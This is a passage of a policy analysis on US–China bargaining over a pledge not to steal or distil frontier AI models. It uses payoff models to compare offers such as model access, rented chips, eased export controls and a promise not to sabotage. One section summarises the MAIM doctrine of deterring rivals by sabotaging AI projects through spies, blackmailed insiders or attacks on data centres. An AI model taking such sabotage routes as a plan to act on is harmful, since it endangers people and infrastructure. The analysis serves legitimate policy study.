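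The reply to Triolo is that talks give Chinese labs no reason to change. Just Security argues that the labs gain a great deal from distillation and face almost no consequences, and that only the US government can impose penalties large enough to change that. It also warns that sanctions would burden American cloud providers and firms that have built products on Chinese models.

The talks survived the summer, and when Xi came to Washington in September, the two presidents agreed on the alert system for AI incidents. This suggests that accusations and threats alone won't drive Beijing away from talks. Triolo could still be right, because he warned about actual sanctions, and the United States had only threatened them.

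In both 2015 and 2026, Xi was due at the White House in late September while the US government was threatening sanctions over stolen technology. He arrived with a promise in 2015, but in 2026 he came without one, and his government denied everything. One likely reason for the difference is that Obama's officials had pressed a single demand for months, whereas before the 2026 meeting Washington announced a proposal for an alert system, which gave China no pledge to accept or refuse. The American threat was also less convincing because one of the president's advisers was publicly dismissing the alarm over Kimi K3.

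### How far the pressure had got by December

The model theft bill seems not to have become law. Its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, and by mid-October the House had passed its version of that bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). A separate bipartisan bill in October proposed federal guidance on defending against distillation (Johnson 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the theft bill and the government to put the accused labs on the Entity List. The July threat against Moonshot doesn't appear to have led to sanctions.

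Chinese developers were nevertheless in difficulty, mostly because it had become harder to copy American models and to get computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.AI had missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a very large new model. One person familiar with the matter said this was partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres, and could delay GLM-5.5 into 2027. Moonshot expected that losing all its overseas computing would lengthen the time between its major models from six months to a year or more.

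These accounts come from unnamed people, but they bear on the dispute over how much distillation matters. If better safeguards can delay a flagship model, its developer was relying on distillation for at least part of the work. The accounts also suggest that Just Security underrated private defences. A safeguard reduces what a lab can gain by copying, even if nobody can prove who did it and no government makes a threat.

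Z.AI responded in part by getting better performance from a smaller model. GLM-5.4, released on 23 November, has 750 billion parameters, and Z.AI says it performs as well as models three or four times its size. Domestic research may be displacing spying here, the reverse of what happened in East Germany.

### Pressure and payment compared

When a threat works, the leader never has to carry it out, whereas a successful side payment requires the leader to provide money or technology in every period. But a failed threat is worse for the leader than a failed payment, because the leader can stop paying a state that steals, but it has to impose the sanctions it threatened, at some cost to its own companies, or show that it was bluffing.

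The leader can also combine a payment with the threat of sanctions. In the earlier game with perfect enforcement, the trailing state needs a payment of at least 3 to sign, and the leader will pay up to 5.5. Suppose that without a pledge the leader would impose sanctions that lower the trailing state's payoff by 2 per period and the leader's by 1. Theft would then be worth less to the trailing state, so it would sign for a payment of 1. The leader would pay up to 6.5 to avoid both the theft and the sanctions.

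The trailing state will accept less in return for signing only while it believes that signing will spare it from sanctions. If it expects the same sanctions either way, it will again demand 3. The threat must therefore outlast changes of president, and the leading state must avoid using the same penalties in other disputes. The American chip rules fit these requirements poorly, because they are meant to slow Chinese AI, and China could not escape them just by promising not to steal. To use them as pressure for a pledge, Washington must be willing to relax some of them when China signs and keeps its word.

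## What access or shared benefits could the leader offer?

The leader could also offer AI models in exchange for a no-theft pledge. In *Sharing the AI Windfall* (2024), Michel Justen suggests that the US government could give narrow AI models, useful mainly for defence, to a rival. In return, the rival would commit to stop certain kinds of high-risk AI development and not to undermine the American lead, for example by stealing frontier model weights. Justen hopes that a secure lead would let American developers slow down for safety work.

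### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Justen sorts what the leader could offer into four overlapping groups: money and resources, access to frontier AI, help with national security, and "seats at the table", meaning a say in how the leader develops and uses AI.

Almost any of these can be benefit-sharing or power-sharing, depending on how much it strengthens the recipient. Letting a rival use a model through an interface the leader controls is benefit-sharing, while giving the rival the weights, offensive weapons or a veto over the leader's decisions is power-sharing. Justen admits the line is blurry. Even money starts to look like power-sharing if the sum is very large and the giver can't take it back.

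Justen thinks the United States might have to share power if it wanted China to stop developing extremely advanced AI. Otherwise, China would fear that the United States could break its word, keep full control of a powerful technology and leave China with nothing. China would give up much less under a no-theft pledge, because it would continue its own research. Benefit-sharing might therefore be enough, provided it was worth as much to China as the theft it gave up. Under Justen's own proposal, China would have to halt some research as well as stop stealing, so the United States would have to offer more.

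*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a bargain in which member states would regulate their most capable AI for safety, share its benefits, and keep dangerous AI away from countries outside the group, partly by denying them chips. The benefits, such as cash or cheap access to models, would compensate members for the burden of the rules. O'Keefe warns that what members receive must be "robust to their defection", meaning that a member shouldn't be able to leave and keep the chips or weights. That condition rules out most kinds of power-sharing.

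O'Keefe's scheme works best for countries that can't build frontier AI, because they would lose access to it if they were expelled. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, also describes benefit-sharing as a way to attract states that aren't at the forefront. China has strong developers of its own, so it has less to lose from expulsion and can ask for more. Dennis, Manning and colleagues discuss rivals only briefly in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025). They think a dominant United States might offer rivals limited benefits as reassurance, but that this would be politically harder and less secure than sharing with other countries.

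An offer to a trailing power has to be worth something to that power without requiring the leader to give up too much. It also matters whether the leader can withdraw the benefit, and whether the offer makes the trailing power less eager to steal.

| Offer | Worth to the trailing power | Cost to the leader | Can the leader withdraw it? | Effect on the wish to steal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored access to a frontier model | High if the model is well ahead of its own | Distillation, and some lost advantage | Yes, but not what the recipient has already copied from its answers | Lower for ordinary uses, about the same for hacking |
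| Defensive cyber tools | High while the leader is ahead in hacking | Fewer weaknesses for its own spies to use | Only future help | Somewhat lower, because the recipient has less to fear |
| Rented computing power | High while chips are scarce | A stronger rival | Yes | Possibly higher |
| Money | Modest for a rich state | The sum itself, and anger at home | Only future payments | About the same |
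| A voice in decisions | Depends on whether the leader has to listen | Slower decisions and less secrecy | Yes, at a diplomatic cost | Lower for plans, about the same for models |

### Access to frontier models

Justen lists several ways the leader could limit what a recipient gets from a model. It could offer a model that is one to three generations old, or one built for a narrow purpose such as health care. It could filter the model's answers, monitor how people use it, and train it to refuse dangerous requests. If the leader kept the weights and served the model through an interface, it could also slow the model down, limit how many copies ran at once, or cut off access.

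An older model is a poor offer to a state that is only a few months behind. An American model from eight months ago would give China little that it lacks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which the gap is large enough to make even an older model valuable. In that scenario, an American AI system can do almost all remote work, the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and China threatens war unless American development slows down. The two countries agree that China can monitor American progress, and China might also get the previous generation of models.

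Access to a current model would be worth more, but if the American accusations of distillation are true, Chinese developers already have some access, and making it legal would mostly save them trouble. The valuable offer would be access to models that American labs don't release to the public, but the labs have the most reason to protect those models.

Any access generous enough to be useful also gives the recipient material for distillation. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which proposed an international body to spread access to advanced AI, noted that developers may restrict access to stop others from imitating their models. Distillation would be hard to spot among a government's ordinary use. A ministry whose 10,000 staff each asked ten questions a day would need only 160 working days to reach the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese firms.

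The leader could reduce distillation by allowing fewer questions or shorter answers, but this would make the access less useful. It could also accept some distillation as part of the deal. The two states would then leave distillation out of the pledge, and China would promise only not to steal weights and algorithmic secrets. American AI companies would object, because they would suffer most of the harm.

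Access that the leader can cut off is also a weak substitute for a model that the trailing state owns. The leader cannot switch off a stolen copy, see what it is used for, or stop the thief from removing its safeguards. An intelligence service is unlikely to hack American targets with a model that Americans monitor. Depending on access would be risky even for peaceful uses. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could threaten to revoke it unless the recipient adopted certain policies. China already worries about technology that foreign owners can turn off, so it would probably use American models for convenience and keep building its own.

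### When access works better than money

As a payment, access has one advantage over money, because a state that can already use a model has less to gain from stealing it. The earlier repeated game can show how much this matters. Let v be what the access is worth to the trailing state in each period, and G what it could still gain per period by stealing. Discovery takes k periods, after which the access ends and both sides steal, leaving the trailing state with 3 per period. It keeps its promise if

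v ≥ (v + G)(1 − dᵏ) + 3dᵏ, which simplifies to v ≥ 3 + G × (1/dᵏ − 1).

If the leader offers money, the gain from theft, G, stays at 4. If it offers access that already provides half of what theft would, G falls to 2. With d at 0.9, this lowers the smallest acceptable payment only from 3.44 to 3.22 if the leader discovers theft after one period, but from 5.10 to 4.05 if discovery takes four periods. The leader will pay at most 4.9, so when theft is slow to detect, access can make a deal possible where money can't.

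The result depends on how much the leader loses by giving access and what the trailing state wants the model for. The leader's loss, including any from distillation, has to stay below 4.9. If the trailing state wants to run customer services or write software, access could replace much of what it would steal. If it wants to hack, G stays near 4 and access does no more than money would.

### Defensive cyber tools

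Justen's idea of sharing mainly defensive models is hard to apply to cybersecurity, because a model that can find flaws to repair can also find flaws to attack. The leader could avoid this by sharing a model's findings instead of the model. An American lab could search Chinese banking or power-grid software for flaws and send the owners a list of repairs. But Chinese companies would have to show the lab their code, and they have good reason to refuse after the NSA's operation against Huawei. China gets many of the repairs for software that both countries use anyway, when the makers publish updates, so Washington can't offer those as a concession.

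The United States already shares some safety information with China outside AI. Dennis and colleagues cite its data on objects in orbit, which it gives to China and other countries so that satellites don't collide. It shares the observations but not the sensors that produced them.

Defensive help would be valuable to China because its officials fear that the United States could turn Anthropic's Mythos into a weapon for hacking China, according to a summer 2026 Bloomberg report relayed in The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. They also resent that Anthropic won't let China use the model even for ordinary purposes.

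Some of that fear comes from uncertainty about what Mythos can do, which Lohn counts as a motive for theft. A supervised trial could reduce it without giving China regular access. Justen suggests letting other states add tests to the set that American developers run on their models. Chinese experts could submit tests and see the results while the model stayed in an American data centre. The trial would produce too few answers to be much use for distillation, but it might confirm that the model was as dangerous as Beijing feared, which could make China want a copy even more.

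### Rented computing power

The leader could rent computing power to China instead of selling it chips. RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) argues that American cloud companies should give Chinese customers remote access for a fee. The companies could check whether a customer had links to the Chinese military, and the United States could shut off access at any time. The United States could also negotiate at each renewal, whereas chip buyers need replacements only every three or four years.

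Rented computing power is valuable to Chinese labs. Moonshot reportedly expected to develop its major models much more slowly without it. The drawback for the United States is that providing it would speed up a rival. Washington is currently tightening access, but it could offer to relax its November rule on foreign data centres in return for a pledge not to steal American AI. China might see this as coercion, because Washington would be demanding a pledge for something that Chinese companies could until recently simply buy. Dennis and colleagues describe this tactic, in which a leading state restricts trade and then offers to ease the restrictions as a benefit.

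Renting out computing power may also make theft more attractive, because a lab with more chips can do more with a stolen training method. The leader could forbid customers to run stolen models on rented chips, but the trailing state could move its ordinary work to those chips and run the stolen models on its own chips. Justen suggests renting out computing power only for using existing models, or only for training runs below a certain size. Those limits would slow a rival's research, but the rival could still free its own chips by moving permitted work to the rented ones.

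Rented computing power passes O'Keefe's test better than model weights would, because the leader could cut off a state that broke the pledge. That state would still have any models it had already trained on the rented chips.

### Money

The leader could offer money, which is the most flexible payment and has an exact known cost. But money can't easily make up for the time that theft saves, and it can't buy a hacking model that nobody is selling. China could spend it on more researchers, but it already has good ones, and its labs seem to lack computing power instead.

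Paying would also be hard to defend at home. In discussing how hard it is to win support for sharing AI profits, Dennis and colleagues point out that only five of 31 wealthy countries met the United Nations foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. American voters would probably like paying a rival even less than foreign aid, particularly if the money were a reward for no longer stealing from American companies.

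Offering benefits could also encourage theft. Justen warns that if states expect benefits in return for slowing down their AI programmes, they may speed them up first to gain bargaining power. Similarly, a state that expected benefits for not stealing would have a reason to steal more before talks began. Other countries with capable spies might then ask for similar deals.

### A voice in decisions

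The leader could invite the trailing state to send scientists to safety projects, join ethics commissions or receive regular updates on American AI development. The leader gives up little by making these offers, but they are of little value to the trailing state if the leader can ignore its advice. If the trailing state can block a decision, the leader is sharing power.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would make the United States and China the first members of an executive council governing a worldwide halt to the development of more capable AI. Both would give up far more than stealing each other's AI, however, and the council would have little purpose if they kept racing to develop it.

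China seems even less likely to get a say in an American project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses a joint project of the United States and its allies, and says the project would probably not admit adversaries. It would instead reassure them by sharing information, making verifiable commitments and perhaps accepting inspections. Regular updates might reduce China's need to spy on American plans, but its engineers would still have reasons to steal the models.

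### The refused request for Mythos

In 2026 the United States and its leading AI companies moved away from giving China access. In April, after Anthropic's Mythos model found previously unknown flaws in software, the company set up Project Glasswing to let selected organisations use the model to strengthen their own systems. MacCarthy and Schonander report that by July the project had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, but none was Chinese.

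At a closed meeting in Singapore hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic officials for access to one of the company's AI models, and Anthropic refused. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which relays a New York Times report, adds that the request alarmed the White House's National Security Council. American officials believed Beijing had almost certainly approved it.

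Even indirect access worried the US government. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* relays a report that Anthropic had already given Mythos to about 50 organisations not on the list it showed the government. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration believed had ties to China. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a version with safeguards that Anthropic had released three days earlier. In response, Anthropic withdrew Fable from everyone. The government later lifted the restriction on Fable, but in July it still limited the newer Mythos 5 to approved American users.

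Triolo, the analyst who wanted the US-China talks to cover model theft, called Chinese access to the latest American models "politically radioactive". MacCarthy and Schonander accept that such access might help Chinese institutions defend themselves, but still want to keep it out of the talks.

Anthropic owned the model, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned the request down. A trade may still be possible, because the reports mention no Chinese promise in return, and a request for a free benefit is easier to reject than an offer to stop stealing. But to include such a model in a trade, the US government would have to persuade or compensate its developer, and then defend the decision to a Congress that wants to punish Chinese labs for distillation.

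Access to an existing model also loses value as the trailing power's own developers catch up. In June, Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, said that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. The analyst scaling01 expected it around March 2027. If the later forecast is right, access to Mythos in May 2026 would have put China about ten months ahead of its own developers, but access in December would put it only about three months ahead. A deal that took a year to negotiate would have to promise future models, so the United States would be committing to share models whose abilities it didn't yet know.

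Refusing access has drawbacks too. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, decided to raise outside money for the first time because of Mythos, according to people familiar with his thinking who spoke to Yang, Liu and Osawa of The Information, a technology news site. The company raised $7.4 billion. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended giving other countries access to useful AI applications to reduce their demand for frontier computing of their own. It may be too late for that to work with China, since DeepSeek already has the money and would be unlikely to return it if Anthropic changed its mind.

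China may soon be able to offer access to its own models in return. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), officials discussed new export limits and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. If Beijing adopted the limits, each government could offer to open some of its models to the other. Washington would find this easier to defend than a one-sided offer, because American businesses that rely on cheap Chinese models would benefit. Such an exchange would at least fit the subject of the dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to in September, which covers AI's benefits as well as its risks (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

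### The nuclear safety locks

The United States has shared sensitive safety technology with a more dangerous rival before. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) recounts that during the Cold War the United States shared the technology for permissive action links with the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. These locks prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation.

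The United States had a direct interest in the locks on Soviet nuclear weapons, because a missile launched without authorisation could have hit an American city. Earlier contact between experts also helped. RAND contrasts this with China and Pakistan, where a lack of earlier engagement hindered sharing even though other circumstances tended to favour it. American officials also feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which could have increased the overall danger.

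Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, compared American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises his finding that complex technologies are harder to share, because the two sides must work closely together and each risks exposing secrets. For example, explaining in general terms how a lock works reveals much less than helping to install one.

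AI safety methods are often closer to the complex case, and some also make AI more capable, whereas a nuclear lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. RAND gives the example of tests that measure how well a model can hack, which a developer could also use to train a model to hack better. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese labs that are short of chips. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) therefore assesses each area of safety research separately, by how far cooperation would advance capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival opportunities for harm.

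RAND concludes that the United States should probably start with topics that reveal little about the technology, such as risk management and incident reporting. China has more practical experience with incident reporting, because all three of its AI regulations at the time required it. China could therefore offer something useful in return, which would make the exchange look less like a concession by either side.

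The locks are a better precedent for safety cooperation than for offering benefits in exchange for a pledge. The United States shared them because doing so made Americans safer, whatever the Soviet Union promised about espionage. If American officials think a safety tool in Chinese hands would protect Americans, they can't convincingly threaten to withhold it until China stops stealing. Sharing it could still help the two countries reach a pledge later by bringing their experts together, as earlier meetings had done for American and Soviet experts.

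## Could the leader offer restraint in other fields?

In exchange for an agreement, a leading state can also offer to lift a measure that hurts its rival, such as a tariff. The United States and China already bargain this way. Each has proposed lowering tariffs on about $30 billion of imports from the other, AsiaOne reported in November 2026.

Restraint is worth something only if it changes what the leader does. Let H be the harm an action does to the trailing state in each period, and B the leader's benefit from it. If the leader would take the action with probability p without a deal and p′ with one, its promise is worth

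(p − p′) × H

to the trailing state, and costs the leader (p − p′) × B. Suppose a tariff costs the trailing state 5 per period and brings the leader 1. Without a deal the tariff is certain to stay, and with a deal there is a 20% chance that the leader keeps it anyway. The promise is then worth 4 and costs 0.8. In the earlier game with perfect enforcement, the trailing state needs at least 3 to sign and the leader will pay up to 5.5, so both would accept.

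A good concession therefore greatly reduces harm to the trailing state, requires the leader to give up little, and is hard for the leader to take back while the trailing state keeps its word. Easing chip controls, the concession people discuss most, does badly on at least two of these criteria.

### Dropping chip controls

Chinese developers say that limited access to chips holds them back. DeepSeek's founder has called export controls his company's biggest constraint, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025), a reply to critics of the controls. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, says Alibaba and China's national leaders also describe a shortage of computing power. He said this while debating the journalist Sebastian Mallaby on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip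 Bans Aren’t Working*.

Mallaby argued in a 2026 New York Times essay that the controls had failed, according to The Wire China's *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously* (2026). He wants the United States to drop them and pursue a joint strategy with China to stop dangerous AI from spreading, possibly modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. His proposal is mainly meant to keep AI from third parties, but the United States could in principle offer the same concession in exchange for a promise not to steal.

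Mallaby had supported the controls in 2022, but he said on the podcast that he began to doubt them when DeepSeek produced an impressive model in early 2025. Chinese labs could smuggle chips or rent computing power from American cloud companies, and McGuire conceded that renting was legal. Mallaby also thought a lead of three to six months might matter less than how quickly each country put its models to use.

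McGuire replied that the controls were always supposed to work slowly. Each generation of models takes more chips to train, so staying six months behind gets more expensive. If the lead grew to 18 or 24 months, he said, faster adoption could not make up for it.

Mallaby's proposed trade makes sense only if the controls hurt China a good deal, through delays and smugglers' prices for example, while doing little to protect the American lead. If the controls have failed completely, lifting them gives China nothing, so it has no reason to offer anything in return. The controls could be hurting China without doing much to protect the lead, but most of the evidence that they hurt China is also evidence that they slow its AI, which is what Washington wants from them.

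### Chips outlast the promise

A government can restore a tariff soon after its rival breaks a promise, but it can't take back chips it has delivered. Suppose the leader delivers all the promised chips when the pledge is signed, and they are worth 3.5 per period to the trailing state. That is more than the 3 it gives up by not stealing, so it signs. But it then gets the 3.5 whether or not it keeps its promise, so the delivered chips don't deter it from stealing. Only the threat of withholding future shipments can do that, so the leader would have to sell in small batches.

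Like rented computing power, chips could also make theft more attractive. In the repeated game, if extra chips raised the trailing state's gain from theft from 4 to 5, the smallest payment it would accept at a discount factor of 0.9 would rise from 3.44 to 4.56. The leader would pay at most 4.9 if its own losses didn't change, so the range of payments both states would accept would shrink from 1.46 to 0.34.

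McGuire thought large sales of the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip, would give China a "massive boost", perhaps matching what it could make itself in a year. He also pointed out that American AI companies are short of chips, which makes sales to China harder to justify. If he is right, each sale could strengthen the leader's rival and leave the leader's own companies with fewer chips.

How much the leader would lose by selling chips depends on how close superintelligence is. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called the decision to sell H200s "nuts", according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*. But Sullivan and Tal Feldman also wrote in Foreign Affairs that many decisions about chip controls depend on whether AI is accelerating toward superintelligence or about to plateau. If progress is accelerating,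 a few years of extra computing power could decide who gets there first, and no promise about theft would be worth that risk. If progress levels off, the United States would lose less by selling and would keep a large market.

### What happened when Washington offered the H200

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, and the new licensing policy took effect on 15 January, according to *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). IFP estimated that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier controls. Huawei didn't plan to match the H200 until the end of 2027 at the earliest. Asia Times' *America's chip export controls are working* (2026) quotes IFP as saying that Chinese labs could use H200s to build supercomputers that perform about as well as the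 best American ones, at a higher cost.

Sullivan said China's leaders couldn't "believe their luck". The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that the United States was getting little in return and that China didn't even want the chips. The article turned out to be closer to the truth than Sullivan.

Washington licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing didn't allow the first deliveries until August, and it approved them case by case. Each company's American license was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale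 imports, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). Several of China's biggest internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping any. She didn't say why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Three days later Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders" from China, which wanted to build its own chip industry.

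The chips piled up in Hong Kong suggest that Bessent was only half right. Chinese companies wanted the chips, but their government held them back. That government would be the one signing a pledge, and a concession that Alibaba would love but Beijing would rather not use would give it little reason to sign.

Beijing also has reason to doubt that any easing would last. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* argues that China expects Washington to cut off its chip supply at any time, and so will keep subsidising its own industry whether or not the United States pauses the controls. In the formula, p′ is high, meaning Beijing thinks the restrictions would quite likely return even if it kept its side of the deal. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chip sales to China, so a president might not be able to deliver what he promised.

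Still, I would not conclude from the H200 that computing power is worthless as a payment.

The H200 is Nvidia's second-tier chip, and Beijing might answer differently if Washington offered the newest ones. Chinese labs have also been using American chips in foreign data centres, which Beijing's import limits don't prevent.

Washington's November rule began to close that route. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries must now identify their end users. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences. Exporters have 90 days to get them. The rule's stated purpose, quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), is to make it harder for companies based in "countries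 of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. Relaxing this rule is probably now worth more to China than another offer of H200s.

Beijing might want chipmaking equipment most of all, since that would help it stop depending on American chips. But access to this equipment would be the hardest concession for the United States to reverse. McGuire calls equipment the foundation of the controls, and says five companies, three of them American, make most of the advanced machines. The other two are Dutch and Japanese, so the Dutch and Japanese governments might also have to agree.

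Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that controls on chips and hardware alone can keep China from developing advanced AI. That weakens the case for the controls, but it also limits what Washington can get from China in return for lifting them.

### A promise not to sabotage

The United States could promise not to sabotage Chinese AI projects. The promise is valuable only if China fears sabotage, which it should, according to one well-known paper.

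In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that states will deter each other from trying to dominate the world with AI by threatening to disable any project that attempts it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin by spying on a rival's project to learn what to attack. It could then use hackers or blackmailed insiders to secretly spoil a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort it could bomb the building. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think AI powers are already in this situation, because such projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

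Suppose China believes there is a 12% chance in each period that the United States will sabotage its AI, which would do China 30 units of harm. An American promise that cut the chance to 2% would be worth 3 units per period to China, just enough to make up for giving up theft. If China thought the chance was 5%, a promise that cut it to 2% would be worth only 0.9. China can't rule out sabotage, because the United States and Israel are widely believed to have damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer worm.

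An American promise not to sabotage Chinese AI projects would be weakest when China was about to overtake the United States, because the temptation to break it would then be strongest. China might also have to make the same promise. It would then be giving up both theft and sabotage, its two ways of stopping an American monopoly, and would presumably ask for much more in return. A promise by the United States alone would suit China better, but it would leave American labs exposed to Chinese sabotage.

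Critics of MAIM doubt that the threat works. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state must strike first, at a project that hasn't yet harmed anyone. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that states may not be able to tell how close a rival is. They could miss a real breakthrough, or they could attack because of a false alarm.

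China has less to fear from sabotage if the critics are right, so it would offer less in return for a promise not to sabotage. If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right, the threat of sabotage helps keep the peace, and neither side should want to trade it away. Either way, the promise seems unlikely to secure a no-theft pledge by itself.

A promise not to tamper with a rival's models might work better as part of the pledge not to steal them. An intruder who can copy a model's weights can often alter them too, and a lab that finds an intruder may not know which he came to do. If the pledge banned both, investigators wouldn't have to work that out. It would still allow the spying that MAIM depends on, since a state has to know what its rival is building before it can judge whether it is threatened.

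### Cheaper concessions

Tariff cuts on ordinary goods are one of the safest things the United States could offer. They don't give Chinese labs any computing power, and Washington can reverse them. But Washington already uses tariffs to bargain over farm goods and much else, and it can't offer China a tariff cut for not stealing AI if it has already traded that cut for something else.

Dropping the threatened sanctions over distillation would also do little to weaken the United States. Sanctions and a pledge at least concern the same behaviour, so trading one for the other would be natural. So far, though, Washington has mostly made threats, and China may not concede much to avoid sanctions it doesn't expect.

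Washington could also promise not to shut Chinese open models out of the American market. MacCarthy and Schonander note that the United States has no restrictions on open models, and that Chinese developers release theirs openly to embed them in infrastructure at home and abroad. Anyone can already download the weights, so the promise wouldn't make those models more capable. American businesses would keep a cheap supplier, though American AI companies would still face competition they'd rather avoid. The government would surely insist on an exception for military and other sensitive systems. The promise would be worth less if Beijing went ahead with its own limits on foreign access.

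Limits on hostile uses of American AI bear directly on one reason China might steal it. Chinese officials fear that the United States could use Anthropic's Mythos to hack China. Washington could promise not to use such models against hospitals, banks or power grids in peacetime. The November understanding on human involvement in military decisions suggests that the two presidents can agree on how to use AI even while they compete to build it. Bessent said the competition would not affect that understanding.

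The United States would give up little by promising not to carry out such attacks in peacetime, but it would give up more by promising not to prepare for them, because intelligence agencies break into networks well before a war in which they might need the access. China would worry mostly about the preparation. It would also have trouble telling whether a hacker had used an AI model, so it would probably give such a promise little weight.

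None of these concessions is obviously enough on its own to get China to agree. A package of tariff cuts, an end to the sanctions threats and a promise on open models might be enough, and it wouldn't give China the means to build better AI. Nobody has tested whether China would accept such a package.

### Should Washington link these issues at all?

MacCarthy and Schonander oppose trading concessions in the AI safety talks, and specifically reject giving China more powerful chips in return for limits on its open models. When the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Adding chips or tariffs to the agenda would make this likely to happen again.

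McGuire also wants to keep export controls out of the safety talks. But he hopes for agreements that would constrain China's AI development while placing only "modest constraints" on American capabilities. It isn't clear why Beijing would accept such terms without getting something else in return.

The think tank R Street goes further. Its *AI Dialogue with China*, published the week before the May 2026 summit, welcomes talks but warns against signing anything. Its first example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships. Japan withdrew in 1934 and built as it liked, after the other navies had spent years planning around the limits. The second example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street thinks an AI agreement would fare worse still, because no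 measure of AI is as easy to count as a warship's tonnage.

The naval example is a poor comparison for a no-theft pledge. A navy that obeyed the treaty had fewer ships when the treaty collapsed, but a state that doesn't steal is still free to build the best AI it can. The United States would be little worse off if China withdrew, unless it had traded chips for the pledge. The Soviet example is much closer, because theft is also secret and the honest side may not learn of it for years.

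But without a trade China has no reason to give up theft, so refusing to link the issues probably means going without a pledge.

Washington also links these issues already, without admitting it. In November Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions on chip exports to Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, Tang reported. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. If Trump was right, the United States delayed the restrictions to protect relations with China and got no specific promise in return, whereas an explicit deal would at least have specified what China had to do.

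The two governments could negotiate over theft separately from the safety talks. Bessent has a role in both the AI talks and the trade talks, so keeping them apart would take some discipline. But separating them would give the alert system a better chance of surviving if the negotiations over theft broke down.

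## Why would either side trust the other's promise?

Even if Washington offered China enough to make a no-theft pledge worthwhile, either government might refuse because it expected the other to break the deal. Both could be sincere when they signed, but one may be much stronger a few years later and have no reason to keep its word.

### Why shifting power undermines promises

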